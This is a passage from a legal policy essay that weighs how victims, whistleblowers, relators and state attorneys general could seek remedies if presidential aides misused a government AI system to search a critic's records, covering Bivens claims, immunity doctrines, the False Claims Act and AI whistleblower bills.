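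The critics are largely right that private enforcement is also uneven. Burbank and colleagues count it as an advantage that people close to a violation notice what inspectors miss, but the victims of a secret search don't know it happened. Private suits would therefore reach AI programmes that officials announced or somebody leaked, but miss many others. Results also depend on the judges. Farhang estimated that the federal appeals courts' move to the right between 1981 and 1991 reduced job discrimination complaints by about 29%.

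Efforts to weaken these laws have had mixed results. The Reagan administration tried to cap the fees plaintiffs could recover from the government under more than 100 statutes, but Congress did not pass its bill. Farhang concludes that private enforcement is very hard to cut back once Congress has established it. Yet the telephone companies persuaded Congress to end suits already in court.

A right to sue can also lose support when it looks self-serving. The law that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 included a provision letting senators claim at least $500,000 from the government for each time investigators obtained their phone records without the required notice. The provision applied retroactively, so it covered eight senators whose records Jack Smith had subpoenaed (The Washington Times, 2025). A week later, the House voted 426–0 to repeal it (Bloomberg Government, *Republicans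 Clash Over Law That Could Net Senators Millions*, 2025). In January 2026, the House voted 427–0 to attach the repeal to a spending package (Bloomberg Government, *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe*, 2026).

More people would defend a right to sue over AI searches if it belonged to everyone whose records the government misused. AI vendors would still have reason to lobby for the protection from lawsuits that the telephone companies received, and a Congress loyal to the president could grant it while cases were under way. But once plaintiffs had won a final judgment, Congress could not make the courts reopen the case, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995).

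## Damages claims against federal officials

Even without a statute on government AI, the critic could argue that the aides violated the Constitution by searching his records unreasonably or by punishing him for his opinions. If they worked for a state, a federal law would let him sue them personally for damages. Because they work for the White House, he would need a Bivens claim, a suit for damages based directly on the Constitution. The Supreme Court now allows these suits in very few situations.

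### Why state officials are easier to sue

Section 1983, which began as part of the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, lets people sue anyone who uses state authority to violate their federal rights. Justia Verdict's *The Illinois Bivens Act* (2025) explains that Congress left out federal officials because state officials, especially in the South, were then the greater threat.

Victims of federal officers could also sue at the time for an ordinary wrong such as trespass, and the officer lost unless the law had authorised his act. Smith (2026), in *Collateral Accountability*, calls damages suits the oldest check on federal lawlessness. Chief Justice Marshall's 1804 ruling on unlawful presidential orders came in such a suit, and it held a navy captain liable for damages for seizing a Danish ship.

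Since the Westfall Act of 1988, the victim of an ordinary tort committed by a federal employee on the job can sue only the United States, not the employee. The Act makes an exception for suits over constitutional violations, but it does not create a right to bring them. Stark thinks it may be harder to recover damages from federal officials now than ever before (*State Created Damages Remedies Against Federal Officials*, 2026).

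### The rise and decline of Bivens claims

In 1965 federal narcotics agents entered Webster Bivens's flat in Brooklyn without a warrant, handcuffed him in front of his family and searched it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971) that he could seek damages under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, although no statute authorized such a suit. Justice Harlan wrote that for people in Bivens's position "it is damages or nothing". The Court later allowed two more kinds of claim, in a case brought by a woman whom a congressman had fired because of her sex and in a case over the death of a prisoner whose asthma officials had neglected.

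The Supreme Court has allowed no other such claims since 1980. In *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), the former attorney general and other officials were sued by men whom the government had detained in harsh conditions after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Court held that Congress, not judges, should decide whether to allow damages over national security policy. In *Hernandez v. Mesa* (2020), it rejected a claim by the parents of a 15-year-old Mexican boy whom a border agent in Texas had shot across the border. The majority feared interfering in foreign relations.

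*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) has more in common with the AI search. Robert Boule, who ran an inn on the Canadian border, complained that a border agent had thrown him to the ground. The agent allegedly retaliated by contacting the tax authorities, who audited Boule. Six justices held that Boule could not use *Bivens* to claim damages for excessive force, and all nine agreed that he could not use it to claim damages for retaliation against his speech.

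Judges now apply a test with two steps:

1. They ask whether the case differs in any meaningful way from the three that the Court accepted between 1971 and 1980. A different kind of officer or a different legal power can be enough.
2. If it does, they ask whether there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide on damages. A single reason defeats the claim, and an agency's internal complaints procedure can supply one, even if the victim has no right to take part in it.

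The Supreme Court's *Goldey v. Fields* (2025) shows how hard it is to sue federal officials for damages. Andrew Fields, a federal prisoner in Virginia, alleged that guards repeatedly abused him in solitary confinement and, according to SCOTUSblog, refused him the forms he needed to complain. An appeals court let him sue. The justices unanimously reversed without hearing argument, partly because Congress had passed laws on prisoners' lawsuits without providing for damages.

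The critic's claim would almost certainly fail too. Aides who query a database differ from narcotics agents who ransack a flat, so the claim fails at the first step. At the second step, the government could point out that Congress has regulated surveillance and personal records in detail without creating this remedy, and could also cite national security concerns if the system held intelligence reports. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Attkisson v. Holder* (2019), when it refused to let a journalist sue a former attorney general over the alleged hacking of her computers. The critic's complaint that the aides targeted him for his politics would fail under *Egbert* alone. He might also struggle to show that the Fourth Amendment restricts how officials search data the government already holds. *When Washington Won't Answer* (Schultz 2026) describes *Bivens* as narrowed "to near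 irrelevance".

### Immunity for presidents and their aides

In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a president owes no damages for anything within the "outer perimeter" of his duties, whatever his motives. Ernest Fitzgerald, an air force analyst, had sued Richard Nixon over losing his job after he told Congress about the rising cost of a transport plane. The immunity would very probably cover an order to search federal data. It does not cover private conduct, so Bill Clinton had to answer a sexual harassment suit while in office.

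Aides have only qualified immunity, which a plaintiff can overcome by showing that they broke clearly established law, but this usually requires an earlier court decision on closely similar facts. In 1970 Attorney General John Mitchell approved a warrantless wiretap on a member of an antiwar group. The Supreme Court ruled two years later that the Constitution forbids such wiretaps on domestic groups, but it held in *Mitchell v. Forsyth* (1985) that Mitchell owed no damages because the law had been unsettled when he acted.

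The first officials to misuse a new AI system could also claim that the law was unsettled. Judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional, so the next official to do the same thing can claim that the law is still unsettled. Cushing and Masnick, in *7th circuit*, quote appeals judge Don Willett, who compared this to Catch-22: "Plaintiffs must produce precedent even as fewer courts are producing precedent."

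A statutory ban on AI searches would not fully solve this problem. Under *Davis v. Scherer* (1984), an official who breaks a clear statute keeps his immunity from a constitutional claim unless the constitutional right he violated was also clear. The ban would need to create its own right to damages.

### Claims against the government

The critic could also seek damages from the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. He must first file a claim with the agency within two years, and can sue if the agency denies it or takes more than six months to decide. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The conduct must be a wrong under state law, such as invasion of privacy, and a violation of the Constitution alone is not enough.

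People have won compensation for secret surveillance under the Act. For two decades until 1973, the CIA opened letters between Americans and people in the Soviet Union. After the programme became public, three people sued and won $1,000 each, and an appeals court upheld the awards in *Birnbaum v. United States* (1978). The government had relied on the Act's exception for "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve policy judgement. The court rejected this defence because the CIA had no authority to open the letters, and therefore no discretion to exercise.

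The Supreme Court considered the exception again in *Martin v. United States* (2025). In 2017, FBI agents looking for a gang member broke into the wrong house near Atlanta and pointed guns at Trina Martin and her partner while her seven-year-old son was at home. The justices unanimously held that the government cannot defend against claims under this Act by arguing that its officers were carrying out federal duties that override state law. But they held that a 1974 amendment, which allows claims over false arrest and similar wrongs by law enforcement officers, does not remove the discretionary-function exception. They sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the exception covered the raid.

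A precise ban on AI searches would help the critic here too, because an agency cannot successfully defend how it analyses data as a policy choice if a statute specifically forbids what it did. The 1974 amendment would help him less, since it covers only officers with the power to search, seize evidence or make arrests, and White House aides lack that power.

### Rights to damages that Congress has created

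Congress can avoid the limits on *Bivens* by authorising damages itself. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), Muslim men alleged that FBI agents had put them on the No Fly List for refusing to inform on their communities. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act allows "appropriate relief" against officials, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that this includes damages from the agents personally. The men still lost, because an appeals court granted the agents qualified immunity in 2024. A statute authorising damages for officials' misuse of AI would therefore also have to address immunity.

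The Right to Record Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, takes a similar approach on a narrower subject. It would let people sue federal officers who retaliate against them for filming, and it lists surveillance as a form of retaliation, according to Cushing in *bivens*.

Another part of the 1871 Ku Klux Klan Act already covers some attempts to stay in power. It allows suits against people who conspire to use force, intimidation or threats to keep federal officials from doing their duties. Members of Congress and police officers used it to sue Donald Trump over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. They alleged that he had conspired to stop Congress from certifying his defeat.

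Trump claimed absolute immunity, but the federal appeals court in Washington rejected his argument in *Blassingame v. Trump* (2023). The court distinguished a president acting as "office-holder" from one acting as "office-seeker". A president who campaigns for a second term is doing what any candidate does, so his immunity does not cover it. The court left Trump free to produce evidence that his acts had been official. In March 2025 his own Justice Department certified that he had acted within the scope of his office. Under the Westfall Act, that would make the United States the defendant in his place on the state-law claims, but not on those under the 1871 Act. Four years after the attack, the suits had not reached trial.

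*Blassingame* is more useful against a president who incites a crowd than against one who misuses the government, because any candidate can speak at a rally, as Trump did, but only an office-holder can order a search of federal records. This part of the 1871 Act also requires force or threats, so it would cover armed robots that kept members of Congress out of the Capitol but not a secret search.

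### State laws against federal officers

States have begun to write their own versions of section 1983 for federal officers. Stark notes that California, Maine, Massachusetts and New Jersey have long had laws whose wording seems to allow suits against these officers. In August 2026, an NPR broadcast (archived by Stealth Edit Watch) listed seven states with new laws of this kind: Illinois, Vermont, New York, Connecticut, Maryland, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. California followed in September with its No Kings Act, which covers federal, state and local officers (Allen 2026, *Protect Democracy applauds Governor Newsom’s signing of the No Kings Act*). Maryland's law also lets the state attorney general sue (Southern Maryland Chronicle 2026).

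Supporters rely on the Westfall Act's exception for suits over violations of the Constitution, which does not specify that a federal law must create the suit. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that reading. A lawsuit in Maine may test it. Carvajal-Muñoz is suing immigration agents there for unlawful detention, excessive force and racial profiling. He relies on the state's older civil rights law, as Bolts' *This Maine Lawsuit is Testing the Boundaries of Suing Federal Immigration Agents* explains. The Department of Homeland Security denies racial profiling.

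The main federal challenge is to the Illinois Bivens Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 9 December 2025. The Act applies only to people who knowingly violate the Constitution during civil immigration enforcement, and they keep qualified immunity, according to Axios' *States testing limits of ICE, CBP agent immunity* (2026). Successful plaintiffs can recover punitive damages and legal fees. The Justice Department sued within two weeks of the signing, arguing that the Act regulates and discriminates against the federal government.

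Judge David Dugan refused in August 2026 to dismiss the Justice Department's suit. He held only that the government had a plausible case and did not strike down the Act. The government's motion for a final ruling is due on 14 December 2026, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois* lists a trial date in January 2028. Dugan may be inclined to rule against Illinois. He wrote that law enforcement cannot do its work while weighing conflicting state laws, according to Law & Crime's *Trump-appointed judge denies state's attempt to rein in ICE*.

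California's law should be easier to defend because it treats all officers alike, which weakens the charge of discrimination, and because it enforces a Constitution that federal officers already have to obey. The Justice Department has also sued Connecticut, but over rules on force, masks and identification, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Connecticut* (2026) shows. After a judge blocked the mask and identification rules in November, two leaders of the state senate said residents could still sue in state court over constitutional violations, according to Cedar News' *Duff, Winfield* (2026).

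The Illinois law would not help the critic, because the aides were not enforcing immigration law. A law like California's might help if his state had one. But the aides could move the case to federal court and claim Supremacy Clause immunity there, and he would still have to prove that the search violated the Constitution.

### Does liability make officials timid?

The Justice Department accuses Illinois of threatening officers with "ruinous" liability, and its lawyers predict that people will use the law to "threaten and harass" those officers, as Capitol News Illinois reported. Judges have worried about this for decades. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1949 that the burden of a trial and the danger of its outcome would "dampen the ardor of all but the most resolute" officials. A tax inspector who risked losing his house over every audit might well leave powerful people alone.

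In practice, officials almost never pay damages themselves. *The Myth of Personal Liability* (Pfander, Reinert and Schwartz, 2020) examined 171 successful Bivens cases against federal prison service employees between 2007 and 2017. Employees or their insurers contributed in only eight, paying about $61,000 of the roughly $19 million that plaintiffs received in total, or 0.3%. The government paid the rest, often by settling under the Federal Tort Claims Act on the condition that the plaintiff drop the claim against the employee.

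Plaintiffs won fairly often before the Supreme Court's recent decisions. Reinert's *Measuring the Success of Bivens Litigation* (2010) examined 244 suits filed over three years in five federal trial courts. Counting settlements as successes, it found success rates from 16% to more than 40%, depending on the type of case and whether the plaintiff had a lawyer. Judges dismissed only about 2% of the suits because of qualified immunity. Lawyers used to cite a lower figure, 30 judgments from some 12,000 Bivens suits, which left out settlements.

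These studies undermine the claim that damages ruin officials, but they do not show that officials are unafraid of being sued. A lawsuit takes time and causes worry even when someone else pays, and some officials may not know that the government usually pays. The payment figures come from one agency, whose staff face many routine claims. Reinert's low figure for qualified immunity probably understates its effect on a case about AI, where precedents would be scarce.

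It would be useful if fear of being sued made officials hesitate when the president asks them to break the law. But that fear will hardly deter them if his own Justice Department pays their damages. The department's rules allow but do not require it to reimburse employees, so a later administration could leave the officials to pay. An official who expects the president's party to lose the next election therefore has more to fear than one who expects it to stay in power.

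## Whistleblowers and suits brought on the government's behalf

Only the White House and the vendor know about the secret search, so every remedy described so far depends on an insider revealing it. Federal law encourages insiders to come forward by paying people who expose fraud against the government and by protecting the jobs of some who report other wrongdoing.

### How a qui tam suit works

The payments come from the False Claims Act, which Abraham Lincoln signed in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union army. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Either the Justice Department or a private person can sue for this money. In a private suit, called a qui tam suit, the person suing (the relator) does so in the government's name for a share of the money.

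A relator can sue without having been harmed. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress had in effect assigned part of the government's claim to the relator, so the government's loss is enough to give the relator standing. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* had no assigned claim and had to show an injury of their own.

The suit has four stages:

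1. The relator files the complaint under seal, which hides it from the public and the defendant, and gives a copy and the supporting evidence to the Justice Department.
2. The department has 60 days to investigate. Judges can extend this for good cause, and investigations often take years.
3. The department decides whether to join the case. If it joins, it takes the lead. If it declines, the relator can carry on alone.
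4. If the case succeeds, the relator usually receives 15–25% of the money when the department joined and 25–30% when it did not.

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, up from the previous record of 980, set a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The $6.8 billion was also a record, and most of it came from health care cases. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the total.

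Relators' apparent success without the department in fiscal year 2025 comes largely from one judgment. Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025* puts the share of qui tam money from cases the department had not joined at 43%, or about $2.3 billion. About $1.6 billion of that is a judgment against the drug company Janssen, which has appealed, and the government has not yet received any of the money, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

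### A vendor that lies about its system

Suppose Congress made every company that sells AI to the government certify that it obeys the legal limits on the system's use. The vendor in the secret search would then be lying whenever it sent an invoice, and one of its engineers could file a qui tam suit. If the vendor had received $5 million and a court counted all of it as the government's loss, the vendor would owe $15 million. The engineer would get at least $3.75 million of that if the Justice Department did not join the suit.

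The department already uses the Act this way against contractors that break cybersecurity rules. In May 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not secured a computer system it used for defence work. A former engineering director had brought the case and received about $1.5 million.

The engineer would face a harder problem than Raytheon's whistleblower did, because the officials paying the vendor wanted the illegal search. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material, meaning it could affect the government's decision to pay. If officials pay a bill knowing that the company broke a rule, their payment is strong evidence that the rule was not material. The engineer could reply that a few aides cannot waive a limit set by Congress, and Congress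 could settle the matter by writing that into a statute.

President Trump's January 2025 executive order on diversity programmes is a recent model for such wording. It requires contractors to certify that they run no illegal diversity programmes and to agree that their compliance is material under the False Claims Act. The order also shows the danger that an administration could use certifications against companies whose policies it dislikes.

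The Act is much weaker against the officials themselves. They did not ask for money, although a relator could argue that they caused the vendor to make false claims. Courts cannot hear a qui tam suit against a senior executive official if it rests on information the government already had, and the aides could argue that their own knowledge counts as the government's. Sovereign immunity protects the agencies. If the vendor worked for free, there would be no false claim, though the agency might have broken the Antideficiency Act's ban on accepting unpaid services.

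### The Justice Department's power to end a case

The engineer has to send his evidence to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. While the suit is under seal, he may not reveal it, but the attorney general can tell the White House about it.

The department can also end the case. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, accused a company he had worked for of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The department declined to join the suit, but years later asked the judge to dismiss it. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the government may join late and have a case dismissed over the relator's objection. The judge must offer the relator a hearing, but should normally grant the dismissal if the government gives a reasonable argument that the burdens of the case outweigh its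 benefits.

That argument can rest partly on policy. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, and alleged that the trial data were unreliable. The government declined to join her suit but later had it dismissed, partly because it conflicted with public-health policy. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026, and Willett (2026) wrote for the court in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that such claims "remain the Government's to control". An administration could probably give a respectable reason for ending the engineer's case too, such as the cost of protecting classified records.

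Jackson also lost her claim that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation, even though it dismissed her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. The Act protects employees who try to stop fraud on the government, and the courts found that she had not adequately alleged that she had tried to stop such fraud or that Ventavia knew she had. An engineer who told his managers that the search was illegal but never mentioned false invoices could lose for the same reason.

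Even a suit that the department gets dismissed might do some good. Judges usually unseal the complaint once the department has decided how to proceed, and the critic could then learn of the search. The dismissal in *Jackson* also left the government free to bring the claims again, so a later administration could revive a case dismissed this way, generally within six years of the fraud.

### The constitutional dispute over relators

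Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, accused her employer and several health companies of exaggerating how ill their Medicare patients were. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Mizelle held that the qui tam provisions were unconstitutional and dismissed her case. Mizelle reasoned that a relator, the private person who brings such a suit for the United States, is a federal officer. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint such officers, but relators appoint themselves.

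The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed her on 1 September 2026. It held that an officer must hold a continuing position and that a relator does not, because the role is temporary, it carries no regular pay, and nobody can take over if the relator drops out (Crowell & Moring, *Next Stop, Supreme Court?*, 2026). Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge, and Mintz (2026) thinks their agreement makes the Supreme Court less likely to take up the question.

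The Eleventh Circuit left Mizelle to decide two broader objections, based on the Vesting Clause and the Take Care Clause. The first clause gives the executive power to the president, and the second makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Opponents of qui tam suits argue that recovering money for the United States is executive work, and that relators do it without answering to the president. Law360's *Justices FTC Ruling Weakens Qui Tams Constitutional Base* (2026) contends that *Trump v. Slaughter*, which put lawsuits for the United States under the president's control, strengthens this argument. Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett had already said in *Polansky* that there were "substantial arguments" against the qui tam provisions.

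Defenders of the provisions note that the first Congress passed several laws that let informers sue for a share of a penalty. They add that the relator owns part of the claim and that the government can take over or end the case. The Justice Department has defended the provisions under both Biden and Trump, perhaps partly because relators bring in so much money and the department keeps so much control over their cases.

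Other courts could decide the question first. Janssen has raised all three objections in its appeal to the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. The court heard argument in March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Third Circuit Considers Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), and the case was still pending in September. The full Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the provisions in 2001. Two of its judges have since called for it to reconsider, as Ropes & Gray notes.

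The qui tam provisions will probably survive if the Supreme Court thinks the government has enough control over the suits. But that control also lets a president's Justice Department protect his aides. A new law that let relators sue over AI abuses without the department's veto would be more useful but much harder to defend in court. Ordinary private suits are safer from the objection that the government has too little control, because the plaintiff sues over his own injury.

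### Where a federal employee can report

Now suppose the insider is a civil servant at the agency that supplied the mortgage files. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids agencies from punishing most employees for reporting a breach of the law. An employee who gives secret information to a journalist may lose that protection, and may be prosecuted if the information is classified. The official channels for reporting are safer, but the president has some control over nearly all of them.

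| Channel | What it can do | The president's control |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Investigate an agency and report to its head and Congress | Can dismiss most of them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons |
| Office of Special Counsel | Make an agency investigate a disclosure; seek to halt a retaliatory firing | Dismissed its head in 2025 |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Order an agency to take back an employee it fired illegally | Can dismiss its members at will, under a 2025 appeals court ruling |
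| Director of national intelligence | Pass urgent complaints from intelligence staff to Congress | Can dismiss the director at will |
| Congressional committees | Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | No formal control, but his party may hold the majority |

Inspectors general work inside agencies and look for waste, fraud and lawbreaking. They can demand their agency's records and subpoena documents from private companies, including the vendor. They cannot prosecute, and must report suspected crimes to the attorney general. The White House has no inspector general.

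The Office of Special Counsel is an independent agency unrelated to the special counsels who prosecute crimes. The law allowed the president to dismiss its head, Hampton Dellinger, only for poor performance or misconduct. Trump fired him in February 2025 without citing either. Dellinger sued, and a court order kept him in office for a few weeks. During that time he challenged the mass firing of recently hired employees, and the Merit Systems Protection Board halted several of the dismissals, as Fortune (2025) reported. A trial judge ruled that Dellinger's own dismissal was illegal because the job required independence from the president. Days later an appeals court let Trump remove him, and he dropped the case.

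The Board has lost its independence too. The D.C. Circuit ruled in December 2025 that the president may dismiss its members at will, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). In March 2026 the Board accepted that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reported in June that the full bench of a federal appeals court has agreed to review that decision.

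If the Board's view prevails, many whistleblowers in responsible posts would lose their job protection. But one trial judge has rejected the administration's broader claim about the president's power. The Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, in July 2025 with an email that cited the president's constitutional authority. She alleges that she was dismissed because of her father, the former FBI director James Comey. In October 2026 the judge held in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) that Congress may protect prosecutors like her from dismissal without cause.

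Employees of the intelligence agencies have less protection than most other federal employees. They cannot take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, and mostly depend on inspectors general and other executive branch officials. An agency can also withdraw their security clearance, which usually costs them their job. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review the reasons for such a decision.

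### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 a CIA officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, his likely opponent in the next election. The officer used a 1998 law that lets intelligence employees report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible. If it is, the director of national intelligence has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

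Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers advised that the law did not apply because the president's call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. They treated the call as a possible crime for the Justice Department to consider, and the department decided not to pursue it.

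Atkinson then wrote to the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The pressure that followed led the White House to release a record of the call and then the complaint, both within three weeks of his letter. The House later impeached Trump. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020 and criticised him for taking the complaint to Congress.

Congress amended the law in 2022 so that the inspector general alone decides whether a complaint is urgent. This closes the gap Maguire relied on, but the president can still replace the inspector general.

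It is encouraging that a single official's letter was enough to defeat the White House's attempt to keep the complaint from Congress. But the CIA officer had not heard the call and relied on what more than half a dozen other officials had said. If software had done those officials' work, the officer might have learned nothing. The system also sends complaints to Congress, not to victims, so a critic whose records the aides had searched would find out only if a committee made the matter public. In this case, Democrats controlled the House and wanted to publicize it.

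### The inspectors general dismissed in 2025

Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, four days into his second term. The dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet departments with an inspector general, and each official received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to TribLive. Under rules Congress tightened in 2022, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive, case-specific reason before removing an inspector general, but Trump gave neither.

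Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, as Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported. An injunction requires irreparable harm, and she did not think losing 30 days in office qualified. If she had reinstated them, Trump could also have given the proper notice and dismissed them again a month later. She put off deciding on other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for motions on the rest of the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

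She considered only what the inspectors lost. The notice period also gives Congress a month to ask what the inspectors were investigating before they lose access to their files. That safeguard failed in January 2025 because the agencies cut off the inspectors' access to their offices and computers. A president who feared an inquiry into the secret search could do the same, and under this precedent the worst legal consequence might be owing back pay.

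### Employees of AI companies

As AI takes over work that civil servants used to do, the people who know how a president is using it will more often work for the vendor. Since 2013, a statute has barred federal contractors from punishing employees who report contract-related violations of law to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. The statute does not cover work for the intelligence agencies, so a president's aides could weaken protection for the vendor's engineers by running the contract through one of those agencies.

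The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, but Congress has not passed it. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

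Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial danger to the public or any breach of federal law in the development or use of AI. They could report to managers, regulators, the attorney general or any member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and a confidentiality agreement could not take these rights away. The employee would first complain to the secretary of labor, a member of the president's cabinet, but could go to court if the secretary had not ruled within 180 days.

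Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps, two of which matter especially here. The bill does not protect reports to state attorneys general about breaches of state AI laws, although a state may be the only government willing to act. It also does not protect an engineer who refuses an illegal order. An engineer told to build the secret search should be able to refuse without losing his job. Gitau and colleagues also point out that outside experts who test a company's models under an unpaid agreement would have no protection.

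California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the largest AI developers who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It covers only staff whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, and only when they report a breach of SB 53 itself or a danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. It would not protect an employee who reported a search of mortgage files belonging to the president's critics, because that meets neither test. The biggest companies must also let the employees the law covers report anonymously inside the firm.

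California's general whistleblower law would protect an engineer better. It covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to a government agency, or who refuses to take part in such a breach. If Congress had banned the search, an engineer in California could tell a state prosecutor what he knew, and his employer could not lawfully fire him for it. He would still risk prosecution if he handed over classified records, because a state law cannot authorise that.

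## Lawsuits by state attorneys general

A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, could act on the engineer's report. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and the governor, legislature or highest court makes the choice in the others. The president cannot dismiss state attorneys general. They can sue the federal government in their state's name. They also enforce state law against companies, and can usually demand a company's documents before deciding whether to sue.

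The independence of state attorneys general does not protect them from federal prosecutors. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, had won a civil fraud case against Donald Trump. In September 2025, Trump publicly urged the US attorney general to prosecute her, and within weeks a federal grand jury indicted her on charges related to a mortgage. A judge dismissed the case in November because the prosecutor who brought it held her post unlawfully, and two more grand juries then declined to charge James.

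### When a state can sue the United States

Like any other plaintiff, a state needs standing to sue, and harm to its own money or property is the most reliable basis for it. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), six Republican-led states challenged a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Missouri could sue because a loan company the state had created would lose some $44 million a year in fees. A state can also sue when the federal government interferes with its governmental powers, such as making and enforcing laws.

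A state generally cannot sue the United States just to protect its citizens. In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), Massachusetts objected to federal grants for the care of mothers and infants. The Supreme Court answered that the state's people are also citizens of the United States, and that the federal government represents them as such. Just Security's *A Survey of Sovereign Standing* (2026) lists suits on behalf of citizens as one of three routes into court, and states still bring them. But the Court repeated the *Mellon* rule in 2023, so if the president's aides searched Californians' records, California could not sue on that ground alone.

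The Supreme Court was more generous to states in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and argued that it was losing coastal land to rising seas. The Court let it sue by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that states deserve "special solicitude", partly because Congress had given them a right to challenge the agency's refusal. A law on government AI could give states a similar right, which would help them most where they had also suffered an injury of their own.

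The Court has since been stricter. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana sued the Biden administration for arresting too few immigrants, which they said made them spend more on prisons and public services. The Court rejected the suit 8–1. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on *Linda R.S.*, the child-support case in which the Court rejected a private citizen's attempt to force a prosecution. A state therefore could not make the Justice Department charge the aides, even if it could show a financial loss.

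The latest ruling, reproduced in LAW.co's *Trump v. California* (2026), makes it harder for states to sue before a plan takes effect. President Trump had ordered the Department of Homeland Security to compile lists of adult citizens in each state. In the same order, he told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who give ballots to ineligible voters, and the Postal Service to propose new rules for ballot envelopes. A group of states won an injunction, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 24 August 2026. The majority thought the states probably lacked standing because the order instructed only federal officials, and any harm depended on what those officials did next.

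Justice Sotomayor, one of three dissenters, objected that the majority had read the parts of the order in isolation. The government had admitted that it might use the lists solely for law enforcement after the election. An order to build the AI search would likewise combine a database with a set of targets for prosecutors. Under this ruling, a state would probably have to wait to sue until officials used the system in a way that harmed the state.

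The wait to sue can be short when the government acts in public. The Court said that states could challenge a final postal rule if it harmed them. The Progressive State Leaders Committee, an advocacy group that tracks these cases, lists a suit against a new postal rule dated 26 August, two days after the decision. If aides ran a search in secret, states would have no published rule to challenge.

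### How often states win

Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, keeps the best-known database of suits that two or more states bring together. The Hill's *States sue Trump administration at record pace* uses his totals for George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Farnsworth and Linford's *Judicial Federalism* combines his data with some of their own to count the suits in Trump's first term and calculate success rates. The total for Joe Biden comes from Ballotpedia's *Multistate lawsuits against the federal government during the Biden administration*, and the latest figure from Bloomberg Government's *States Versus Trump*.

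| President | Multistate suits | Success rate of the opposing party's states |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush (eight years) | 76 | No figure |
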